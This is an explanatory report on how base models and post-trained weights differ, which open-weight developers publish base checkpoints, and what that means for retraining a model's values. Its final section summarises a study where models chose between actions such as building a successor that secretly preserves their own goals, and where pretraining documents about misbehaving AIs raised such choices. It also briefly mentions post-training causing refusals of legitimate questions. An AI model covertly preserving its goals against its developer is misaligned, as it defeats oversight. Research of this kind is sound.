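# Publishing base models or only post-trained weights, and what it means for changing a model's values

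## What is a base model, and what does post-training add to it?

A base model is a large language model that has only been through pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. It continues text and has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. It produces a model that answers questions, follows instructions, declines some requests, and takes or avoids positions on contested subjects.

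Some organisations that publish models for download release the base model along with the finished assistant, while others release only the assistant. The difference matters most to people who want a model with different values from those its developer trained in, because it determines which stage of training they can start from.

### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The study found that", in Barolo's illustration, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller shares to thousands of others. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that really came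 next in the document. The penalty for a passage of $T$ tokens, called the cross-entropy loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside the network that determine its output. If "participants" was the right word, a probability of 8% costs about 2.5 (using natural logarithms), and 16% would have cost about 1.8. After each batch of text the training program nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers, and that is what lets the process run over trillions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

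A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at some moment in training. The base model is one checkpoint and the finished assistant is a later one, normally with the same layout and number of weights. Anyone who has both can therefore subtract one from the other, number by number, to get the weight difference.

### One model through its stages

The training of Olmo 3 is unusually easy to follow because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the data and checkpoints for every stage. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also reports how long each stage took for Olmo 3 Think 32B, a model with 32 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

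| Stage | Training data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text | about 45 days |
| Mid-training | 100 billion selected tokens, heavy in mathematics, code and question answering | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, including many long scientific documents | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | prompts with model-written responses that include long reasoning | about 2 days |
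| Preference optimisation | pairs of better and worse responses to the same prompt | 18 hours of computing, several days in practice |
| Reinforcement learning | hard prompts in mathematics, code, instruction following and chat | about 5 days, then 21 more for version 3.1 |

The first three stages all use the next-token loss, but on different text. Pretraining gives the model its grammar, most of its facts and its range of voices. Mid-training is the late phase of pretraining, in which developers lower the learning rate (how much each update changes the weights) and switch to selected data. In Olmo 3, this data already includes some instructions and worked reasoning. The long-context stage then lets the model take in about 65,000 tokens of text at once. The resulting checkpoint is Olmo 3 Base.

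Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but changes the training data again, this time to prompts paired with the responses a good assistant would give. Barolo puts the number of human-written demonstrations used for OpenAI's InstructGPT at roughly 13,000, whereas current developers often use millions, many of them machine-generated. The model learns to treat a question as something to answer, and it also picks up whatever the demonstrations had in common, such as their tone, their length, and the kinds of requests refused in them.

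Demonstrations show one acceptable response and leave open which of two acceptable responses is better. Preference optimisation fills that gap. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called a reward model trains to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model. Ai2 used a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on the pairs themselves. In its standard form, with prompt $x$, preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

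$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and $\pi_0$ gives those of the checkpoint it started from. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the starting checkpoint. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. The formula doesn't depend on why a response was preferred, so it can train a model to favor a correct proof over a wrong one or a guarded answer about abortion over a blunt one.

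In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can do the scoring, by checking a final number or running the code, the scores are called verifiable rewards. This stage mostly builds skill at long problems.

The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days, and much of that time was spent trying out learning rates and evaluating the results. Ai2 also trained the same base in two other ways. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, without written reasoning, and the RL-Zero models go directly from the base to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning.

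### The same prompt before and after

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two related models continue the fragment "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then moves through other topics, including John McCain's Senate seat, a deadline under an internet gambling law, and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by post-training that same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops after two sentences.

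Both models had the fact. The base model continued the text as it was trained to, since a web page containing those words may well go on to a lot of loosely related material. A fragment is also the kind of prompt that suits a base model best. The gap tends to be wider with an instruction, because the base model hasn't been specifically trained to follow it. Barolo shows this with the two versions of a small Mistral model, Ministral 3 3B. The base version continues the instruction as if it were any other text.

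People disagree about how much post-training adds beyond manners. Lambert, who worked on Tülu and Olmo at Ai2, describes what he calls the elicitation view, in which post-training draws out ability the base model already has. His example is OLMoE, a small Ai2 model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when Ai2 redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But he thinks the view fits light post-training better than the heavy reinforcement learning now common in leading models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32B Olmo 3 base model scores 43.8 and Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2. The gain is smaller on BigBenchHard, a mixed reasoning test, where the scores are 77.6 and 88.6. These gaps are approximate because the base and finished scores come from different evaluation suites. Anyone who goes back to the base model to change its values also loses whatever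 skill the developer's post-training added, and has to train that skill again.

### What a release contains

In an open-weight release, the developer posts a model's weights for anyone to download, usually on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The training data and code may stay private. A *paired release* includes the base model and the post-trained model made from it. A *post-trained-only release* leaves out the base model. Alibaba published Qwen3 8B as a pair, whereas OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announces two models that had already been trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A few developers also release checkpoints from intermediate stages. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) posts a separate checkpoint for each post-training stage under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes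 a release with a checkpoint from every major stage, including pretraining.

With any of these, an outside party can run the model on its own machines and train it further. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The cheaper and more common course is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the party trains while the original ones stay fixed. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the usual kind, a matrix of weights $W$ becomes

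$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; thin matrices of width 16 hold about 131,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. The saving is the same whether $W$ comes from a base model or a finished one. An adapter does, however, belong to the checkpoint it was trained on, and may work badly on another.

Both kinds of release let the party change similar things cheaply, but they give it different starting points. A post-trained-only release gives it an assistant that can already converse, reason and perhaps use tools, but that also has the developer's refusals and opinions. New training has to work on top of those. With a base model, the party can shape the assistant's behaviour itself from the first demonstration, provided it has the data and the skill. Tülu 3 is a good example. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) recounts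 how Ai2 took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, ran its own post-training and published the data, code and recipes.

Researchers with both checkpoints can also measure what post-training did. *Represented but misread* (2026) covers six base models from four developers, each with 4 to 12 billion weights, and their post-trained versions. It also follows the change stage by stage for three of them (OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus), which is possible only because their developers released the intermediate checkpoints.

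### Two meanings of "base model"

The term "base model" also has a looser use that causes confusion. People who fine-tune models often use it for whatever checkpoint they started from, even if that was a finished assistant. Hugging Face's labels follow this use. The filter that Barolo recommends for finding fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has "base_model" in its URL, though "Instruct" marks a post-trained model. Hugging Face pages also list gpt-oss-20b as a base model, though OpenAI had trained it to follow the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

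Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, is a more recent case of a post-trained model being described as a base. The company, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, calls it "a good open-weights base for customization". Simon Willison quotes the phrase on his weblog and describes Inkling as a strong base model for fine-tuning on Tinker, the company's training service. Yet Techzine reports that Inkling's training covered instruction following, reasoning and agentic tasks (tasks in which a model takes a series of actions with tools). According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), its final training phase used data generated by other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. "Base" here means a starting point for customization, even though post-training has already shaped the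 model's behaviour.

"Starting checkpoint" is a better name for published weights that an outside party trains further, whichever stage they come from. "Foundation model" does not help much, because *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) uses it for the result of the first, generic round of training, but many people also apply it to finished products.

### Giving a model different values

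Post-training is where developers most deliberately set what a model favours. People write the demonstrations and decide which response in a pair is better. Barolo lists the results researchers encounter: answers that lean towards the annotators' own norms, too much agreement with the user, and refusals of legitimate questions. *Value re-specification* is training by an outside party that replaces the developer's choices about what the model favours, what it refuses and what it says on contested questions. It involves more than removing refusals, because the outside party has to put something definite in their place.

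Suppose a network of Orthodox Jewish schools wants an assistant that follows its community's teaching. If someone asks whether a family may use a lift on the Sabbath, a general-purpose assistant will probably say that practice varies and that the choice is personal. The schools want the assistant to answer from within Jewish law, cite the authorities it relies on, and refer hard cases to a rabbi. Their teachers would write demonstrations of such answers, and preference pairs that rank them above answers treating the teaching as one option among several.

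A public library might want nearly the opposite, an assistant that sets out several views on a contested question and endorses none. On assisted dying, it should give the argument from personal autonomy, the fear of pressure on disabled people, the religious prohibition and doctors' worries, each in terms its supporters would accept, and it should still not pick a side when a user pushes for a verdict. This differs from distributional pluralism, in which a model gives one view each time but, when it is asked the same question many times, its answers divide in the same proportions as a population's.

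The schools and the library both need the value change to be deep. Depth is how widely the new values carry over to situations the training didn't cover, and how well they survive further training. For example, the schools' assistant should still answer from Jewish law when a parent asks about a fertility treatment that none of the demonstrations mentioned, and it should keep doing so after the schools fine-tune it again to teach algebra.

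## Which developers publish base models, and is the practice declining as models grow more capable?

Whether the schools or the library could start from a base model depends on whose model they choose. In February 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.5, a family of models with 0.8 billion to 397 billion weights, and it published base checkpoints for at least five sizes (0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B and 35B-A3B). OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 without publishing a base model for either.

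A name like 35B-A3B describes a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This one has 35 billion weights (called parameters in most documentation) but uses about 3 billion for any one token. The total number of weights determines how much memory the model needs, and the active number largely determines how much computing each token takes. Dense models, the older design, use every weight for every token.

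Qwen describes the 35B-A3B base as "pre-trained only" and recommends it for fine-tuning and research rather than for conversation. But Qwen did train the control tokens that mark where a chat turn begins and ends, so that outside developers building an assistant can fit a LoRA adapter using its chat format without also retraining the embeddings, the table that gives each token its list of numbers. That table holds about 509 million numbers (2,048 for each of 248,320 tokens), so not retraining it saves a good deal of memory.

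OpenAI released gpt-oss without base models. This surprised nobody who follows the field, according to Interconnects' *gpt-oss*, a commentary published in Lambert's newsletter that day, but it "matters substantially for researchers". Lambert thinks dense base models of 1 to 7 billion weights are the most useful for research, and he expected researchers to keep using Qwen almost exclusively. The gpt-oss models are sparse mixtures of experts with weights stored at about 4 bits each, which makes them awkward to experiment on. On this view, their base models would have helped, but less than something like Qwen3.5's 2B and 4B base checkpoints.

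### The release record

The table has one row for each release or model generation. "Yes" means the developer published a base model for at least one size. "No" means there is evidence that it didn't. "Unclear" means the published weights are post-trained and there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a base model is also available.

| Release | Developer | Date | Largest open model, total / active weights | Base published? | Largest confirmed base |
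|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 405B, dense | Yes | 405B |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | March 2025 | 32B, dense | Yes, as Qwen2.5-32B | 32B |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | 235B / 22B | Yes | at least 8B |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1T / 32B | Yes | 1T |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | about 120B / 5.1B | No | none |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | September 2025 | 70B, dense | Yes | 70B |
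| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | November 2025 | 32B, dense | Yes | 32B |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | January 2026 | 400B / 13B | Yes | 400B |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | Yes | 35B / 3B |
| Qwen3.6 | Alibaba | 2026 | 35B / 3B | Unclear | none confirmed |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | mid-2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Unclear | none confirmed |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | 2026 | 2.4T / 95B | Unclear | none confirmed |
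| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | December 2026 | 35B / 3B | Unclear | none confirmed |

The table leaves out Llama 2 and Llama 4, Meta's newer Muse Glimmer, and the DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax, Mistral Large, Gemma, Nemotron, MiMo, Phi, Grok and Inkling families because there was no checked record of their base models. This omitted group is a large part of the field and is still growing. Willison lists GLM-5.4 and Inkling 2 Mini among the releases of late 2026. The counts below therefore cover only seven developers, with Alibaba heavily over-represented, and are not a survey of the field.

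Eight of the thirteen releases included a base model, one did not, and four are unclear. Through the end of 2025, six of seven included one. For 2026, the count is two of six if none of the four unclear releases has a base model, and six of six if all four do. The table is therefore consistent with either a steep decline or no decline. AMD's Instella-MoE, which came with its pretraining checkpoint, would add another 2026 release with a base model.

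### Why there is no ready-made count

The European Open Source AI Index, a database backed by the Dutch Research Council, has a "Base Model Weights" field among the more than a dozen aspects of openness it grades, but the field does not give a reliable count of published base models. The index's *GPT OSS* entry marks base weights as available but links to the repository of the post-trained gpt-oss-120b, the same link it gives for "End User Model Weights". The index's rules allow this because the base field copies the end-user field where the distinction between a base and an end-user model is "not applicable".

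The field is accurate in other cases. The European Open Source AI Index's *QwQ-32B* entry identifies Qwen2.5-32B as the base of Alibaba's reasoning model and lists the base model's weights as available. But a tally of the field would count OpenAI and Alibaba the same way, and someone would have to open every entry to tell them apart.

*What Carries Forward?* (2026) studies how much developers disclose about pretraining, covering 27 open-weight and 14 more fully open entries. It can't supply the number either. The sample leaves out instruction-tuned models unless their documentation describes a distinct base-model release that qualifies, so models released only in post-trained form are more likely to be excluded. The study also scores documentation, using 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and a developer can describe its pretraining at length without publishing the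 base model.

### Are fewer developers publishing base models?

People who follow open models closely have the impression that base models are getting scarcer. Lambert, writing about gpt-oss, listed base models among the things many recent open releases lacked. Half a year later, in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka noted that Arcee AI had compared Trinity Large's base model with that of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from mid-2025. He assumed Arcee had not picked a newer one because "many companies only share their fine-tuned models these days". In March, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, described the Qwen3.5 sizes as "some of them even with base models", which suggests they no longer took a base model for granted.

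These impressions are informed and probably useful, but they are not counts. Lambert also campaigns for American open models that are easy to modify, and he lists base models among the things such models need.

The impressions could also be right even if no developer has changed its practice. gpt-oss was OpenAI's first open language model since GPT-2, so it added a developer that withholds its base models without removing one that publishes them. If most newcomers are companies with a finished product, the share of releases with a base model falls while the number of developers publishing them holds steady or rises. At least three developers published one in 2026 (Arcee AI, Alibaba and AMD), and Arcee's included Trinity-Large-TrueBase, an earlier pretraining checkpoint. The European Open Source AI Index's overview, updated in August 2026, also lists base models from Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative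 and Hugging Face. None of this shows a decline in the number of publishers, but too many developers are missing from the table to rule one out.

### Do developers hold back the base of their largest models?

Qwen3.5 is the best candidate for a model family with base models published only for its smaller sizes. Its largest confirmed base model has 35 billion weights. Its largest model has 397 billion, and Qwen labels the published weights as post-trained. Brand and Lambert write that "some of them" had base models, which implies that at least one size had none at the beginning of March 2026, but they don't specify which.

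Active weights separate the models with confirmed bases from the rest of the family more cleanly than total size does. Every confirmed base has 9 billion active weights or fewer, whereas the three remaining models, 27B, 122B-A10B and 397B-A17B, have 27, 10 and 17 billion. Total size fits less well because the dense 27B model has no confirmed base, yet it is smaller than 35B-A3B, which has one. Active weights are also the better guide to strength here. When Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it advertised the model as a rival to "much larger dense models such as Qwen3.5-27B", which is larger only in active weights. If the three unconfirmed bases were never published, Alibaba may have released the bases of its weaker models, which take less compute to run, and kept those of its stronger ones.

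Other developers have not followed any such rule. Moonshot AI published a base model with a trillion weights (Kimi K2), Meta published one with 405 billion, and Arcee published one with 400 billion. OpenAI withheld the base of a model with 21 billion weights, of which 3.6 billion are active. Of the eight releases in the table that include a base model, six include one at the largest size listed, and the other two are Alibaba's. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of who publishes a base model, though it may matter within one company's range.

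### Have developers that used to publish them stopped?

Moonshot AI looks most like a company that has stopped publishing base models. As of November 2025, its *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection on Hugging Face contained one base model, from July. Two later versions, Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, have no base models of their own. Moonshot may have lost interest in publishing base models, or it may have had no new one to publish. If it made the later versions by giving the July base more post-training, their base was already public.

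This excuse works less well for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which has a new architecture and 2.8 trillion weights. In the model card, Moonshot promises the "full Kimi K3 model weights" but doesn't mention a base checkpoint. The published weights can't serve as one, because Moonshot adapted them to low-precision storage from supervised fine-tuning onwards and the model always reasons before it answers. Moonshot probably released only post-trained weights, though the lack of a mention is weaker evidence than an explicit denial.

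Alibaba offers a cleaner comparison, since it has released a 35B-A3B model three times in ten months:

- Qwen3.5-35B-A3B came out in February 2026 with a base model under the Apache 2.0 licence.
- Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed later in the year. The model card, which Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-GGUF* reproduces, describes a post-trained model.
- Qwen4-35B-A3B arrived in December, again under Apache 2.0. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covers its architecture, licence and deployment options without mentioning a base.

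The models come from the same developer and are nearly the same size, but they differ in capability. (Hugging Face lists the Qwen repository for the newest model at 57 billion weights, presumably because it counts extra components such as the n-gram embeddings, which store numbers for short runs of tokens.) Alibaba Cloud claims that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beats its predecessor by a wide margin at agentic coding. If Alibaba never releases base models for the two newer versions, size can't be the reason, and capability or a change in Alibaba's business becomes a more likely explanation.

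A base model may be missing because the company decided against publishing it, because nobody has got round to uploading it, or because it will be released later. In early December 2026, Qwen4 had only just come out, so a missing base model was weak evidence that Alibaba had stopped publishing them. Alibaba has not announced a policy of ending base releases.

Low demand may also have played a part. Hugging Face's Kimi K2 page showed 4,700 downloads for the base model and 96,300, about twenty times as many, for the Instruct model released the same month. Kimi-K2-Thinking, then a few days old, had 220,000. Downloads understate a base model's importance, since one laboratory can download it once and publish a finished assistant that thousands of people use. Still, a company looking at these counts would see little interest in base models.

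### Closed flagships and tighter licences

Some of the apparent decline in published base models comes from developers not publishing weights at all. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* recounts that Meta gave its Muse Spark model to users of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in April 2026 without publishing the weights. A model like that is available only through the company's own apps or through an API, a paid connection to its servers. Counting it as another missing base model would exaggerate the trend toward publishing only post-trained weights, so the table covers only releases with downloadable weights.

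Alibaba has alternated between withholding and releasing the weights of its top-tier Max models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that the company kept that model's weights closed, as it had with other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba released the next model's weights under a custom licence. In November 2026 the company closed the tier again. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) describes a flagship available only through the API and says Alibaba promised smaller open models, and Qwen4-35B-A3B followed within three weeks.

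Size explains little of this. Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max both have 2.4 trillion weights, and Qwen4-Max, the closed one, uses fewer of them per token (71 billion against 95 billion). Commercial motives are more apparent. Even when Alibaba released Qwen3.8's weights, it kept some features for paying customers. Qwen says the hosted Qwen3.8-Max adds image input, a mode without written reasoning and a longer default context to the downloadable model. The downloadable model is also post-trained.

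A licence determines what people may do with a model's weights, whichever stage of training they come from. A permissive licence therefore doesn't mean that the developer has published the base model. For example, gpt-oss has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence but no published base model. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson argues that licences are generally becoming less permissive, with DeepSeek as an exception, and that Meta and Alibaba have stopped releasing some or all of their models. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen3.8 model both have their own licences. In *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, Constantin (2026) considers Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's licence more important than its design under the EU's AI Act.

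### Is capability the cause?

Non-profit and public projects such as Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative publish base models most reliably. They publish for research and have no comparable product to protect, and their models are smaller than the flagships from Moonshot and Alibaba. The strongest models tend to lack a published base model, but much of that correlation could come from the kind of organisation that can afford to train them.

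The effect of capability is also hard to separate from that of country. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, treats Inkling and Nemotron as rare American exceptions among the year's largest and best-performing open models, so a change in practice at two or three Chinese companies could look like an effect of capability across the whole field. In the table, a developer's country alone predicts little about whether it publishes base models. Moonshot, in China, published a base model with a trillion weights, and Arcee, in the United States, published one with 400 billion, while OpenAI, also in the United States, published none.

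The most direct evidence that capability affects release comes from DeepSeek, and it concerns weights of every kind. In December 2026 the company published a risk policy with three levels, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report on a Chinese technology site, sets out:

1. If a model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights.
2. If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the global frontier, DeepSeek must first analyse whether it crosses certain red lines, reduce the risks and give explicit approval. Publishing the weights also requires an evaluation without guardrails, and DeepSeek must consider a staged release.
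3. If it reaches or passes the global frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show, and record internally, that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) likewise describes the policy as a set of conditions for future releases. As IT之家 reports it, the policy has no separate rule for base models, so a model that fails the third test would stay private in both base and finished form. The thresholds are also relative to what rivals have published. A model that DeepSeek had to hold back at the frontier could drop to the lowest level a year later, once rivals had published something stronger, and DeepSeek could then release it under the policy.

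## How free of the developer's choices is a published base model?

A developer may have trained a published base model on a lot of material that resembles post-training data. Most "base" releases "have some instruction data baked in", according to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's January 2026 announcement of a model it released both with and without such data. This matters to the Orthodox schools and the public library, which would choose a base model largely to avoid undoing another organisation's decisions. Assistant behaviour can also enter a model before post-training in other, less visible ways.

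### Four ways in

Developers add instruction data, meaning prompts followed by good answers, to the later part of pretraining because it tends to raise test scores. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so a model learns much the same thing from these examples in either stage. The stages differ mostly in how much other text is mixed in and in what the developer calls them.

Synthetic text is harder to spot. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) report in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* that DatologyAI, the company that prepared Arcee's training data, used language models to generate over 8 trillion tokens of it. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens were rewritten web pages. DatologyAI turned some pages into questions and answers and gave others a more instructional tone. The facts may come from the original page, but the wording and what gets kept depend on the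 rewriting model. For example, a bitter forum thread about assisted dying could easily become a neat question with a balanced answer.

Ordinary web pages now also contain chatbot output, whether or not the developer wants it. For *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) needed a base model to compare with assistants. They liken OpenAI's old davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic testing contaminated the metal, because they could not rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral had trained on other models' output. The web also has a great deal of writing about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a blocklist for AI and for sinister non-human minds over a pretraining corpus and flagged 9.3% of the data. The list was broad, so that figure probably includes many passing mentions.

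Finally, developers shape a base model through what they leave out of its training data. Some remove hazardous material as a safety measure, and many select pages for their educational value. Even the seemingly neutral educational filter tends to lower toxicity, as Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) note in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* A model trained mostly on educational pages presumably sees less of how angry people argue, which might be a drawback for the library when it needs each side of a dispute put in terms its supporters would recognise.

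### What happened to Qwen3.5-9B-Base?

The label "base" doesn't always make clear whether a model has had post-training. On the model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Alibaba describes the model as "pre-trained only", as it does the 35B-A3B base, but further down it lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training".

The simplest explanation is that someone copied the overview from the card of the finished 9B model, where the entry would be correct. The two models should have the same architecture, so nearly every other line would be the same. This is a guess, and Qwen also trained the chat control tokens in this model, which is a reason to take the second description a bit more seriously. A model learns to use a token from training text that contains it, so the training data must have included those markers. The obvious source is conversations, which would have taught the model something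 about how an assistant replies as well as where a reply stops. Qwen could also have put the markers around ordinary documents, which would have taught it much less.

A user who planned to build a complete post-training process on this checkpoint asked about the contradiction on Hugging Face. The user accepted extra training on raw code, papers and web text as pretraining, but worried about deliberate assistant training, such as supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation, safety training, tool use, and mid-training on chat or instruction data. Qwen had not posted a reply by 28 July 2026.

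The model's page showed about 430,000 downloads in a month, so a lot of people are building on a checkpoint whose history is unclear. If the library fine-tunes the checkpoint and gets a carefully balanced answer on abortion, the library can't tell how much of the balance came from its own demonstrations and how much was already there. But even if Qwen did include some conversations, the checkpoint probably carries much less of the company's post-training than the finished model does.

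### Two developers that published a cleaner version

Arcee AI released two base checkpoints from a single training run. Trinity-Large-TrueBase is the model after 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data and before any annealing (lowering the learning rate during mid-training). Trinity-Large-Base was trained on all 17 trillion tokens with the full recipe. In the model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, Arcee offers the earlier checkpoint for research and for "domain-specific fine-tuning from a clean base", and warns that fine-tuning it takes substantial computing and expertise.

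"Clean" here means free of instruction data. It doesn't mean free of text written by other models. The technical report gives no synthetic share for each phase of training, but its totals allow a rough estimate. DatologyAI prepared a 20-trillion-token mix, with 13 trillion tokens in the first phase and 7 trillion in the two later ones. If all 8 trillion synthetic tokens went into that mix, at least 1 trillion must have been in the first phase, because the later phases don't have room for them. Spread evenly, they would make up 40% of the text, or about 4 trillion of TrueBase's 10 trillion tokens. The real figure is probably closer to 4 trillion than to the minimum, since most of the synthetic text was rewritten web pages and the mix relied most on web text in the first phase. (Arcee's announcement puts the end of that phase at 10 trillion tokens, while the proportions in the report put it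 at about 11 trillion. TrueBase falls inside it on both accounts.)

So TrueBase was probably trained on many questions followed by answers, unless DatologyAI saved all of those rewrites for later. After the main run, Arcee trained the model on longer documents and included FLAN, a public collection of tasks phrased as instructions, to "preserve few-shot and instruction-following capabilities". The word "preserve" implies that the model could already follow instructions to some extent before post-training.

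ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, offers a better controlled comparison. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS Open-Source Models Release* (2025) announced a 36-billion-weight base model in two versions, one with synthetic instruction data in its pretraining and one without. ByteDance said it released both because such data might affect other people's post-training research. The scores below come from the two developers' own tests, which differ in their details, so they are best compared within each pair.

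| Test | Trinity TrueBase | Trinity Base | Seed-OSS without instruction data | Seed-OSS with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.5 | 82.6 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 51.6 | 66.0 | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| MATH (500 problems for Trinity) | 48.2 | 65.2 | 61.3 | 81.7 |
| MBPP (coding; MBPP+ for Trinity) | 81.0 | 88.6 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 40.9 | 43.9 | 35.2 | 31.7 |

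Trinity Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens than TrueBase, so instruction data can't account for all of its lead. The figures in ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) isolate the effect much better. Instruction data added 20 points in mathematics and smaller amounts in coding and on MMLU-Pro. Scores barely changed on general knowledge and fell slightly on graduate science. This uneven pattern suggests that much of the data consisted of mathematics problems with solutions.

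ByteDance's comparison covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It doesn't cover what the two versions refuse or favour, which is what the schools and the library would most want to know. The cleaner version, trained without instruction data, is weaker at mathematics, so an outside party that starts from it has to train that ability back in. Few people seem to want that trade-off, as the version's page showed 214 downloads in a month.

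### Can pretraining data set a model's values?

Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and changing only what the models read about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. There were four versions:

- one with the data as it came,
- one with most discussion of AI filtered out,
- one with extra synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations,
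- one with extra documents about AIs behaving well in them.

The extra documents made up about 1% of the tokens and were written as news stories, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and so on, rather than as instruction-tuning data.

Each of the test's 4,174 questions made the model an AI assistant choosing between two actions, such as building a successor that follows the developer's specification or one that secretly preserves the model's own goals. On questions whose scenarios matched the synthetic documents, the unfiltered base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out the AI discussion lowered this rate to 31%. The documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9%, and the documents about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51%. On questions without matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AIs still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but those about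 badly behaved AIs made no difference.

The study is good evidence that a developer can deliberately put a value into a base model using a small share of the training text. With two options per question, a model that guesses will pick the bad action half the time, and a fall to 9% is far below that. The study is weaker evidence that gloomy writing about AI makes models misbehave, because 45% and 51% are both close to guessing, although the filtered model's 31% does suggest such an effect.

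The effect also outlasted the study's post-training. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the stories late worked nearly as well as including them throughout. Without that prompt, the post-trained model that had seen them throughout chose badly 13.2% of the time, and one that saw them only in a final billion tokens after mid-training, half of them synthetic, did so 15.2% of the time. A full pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, so a developer could shape the values of an existing base model in a tiny fraction of that computing time and still call the result a base model.

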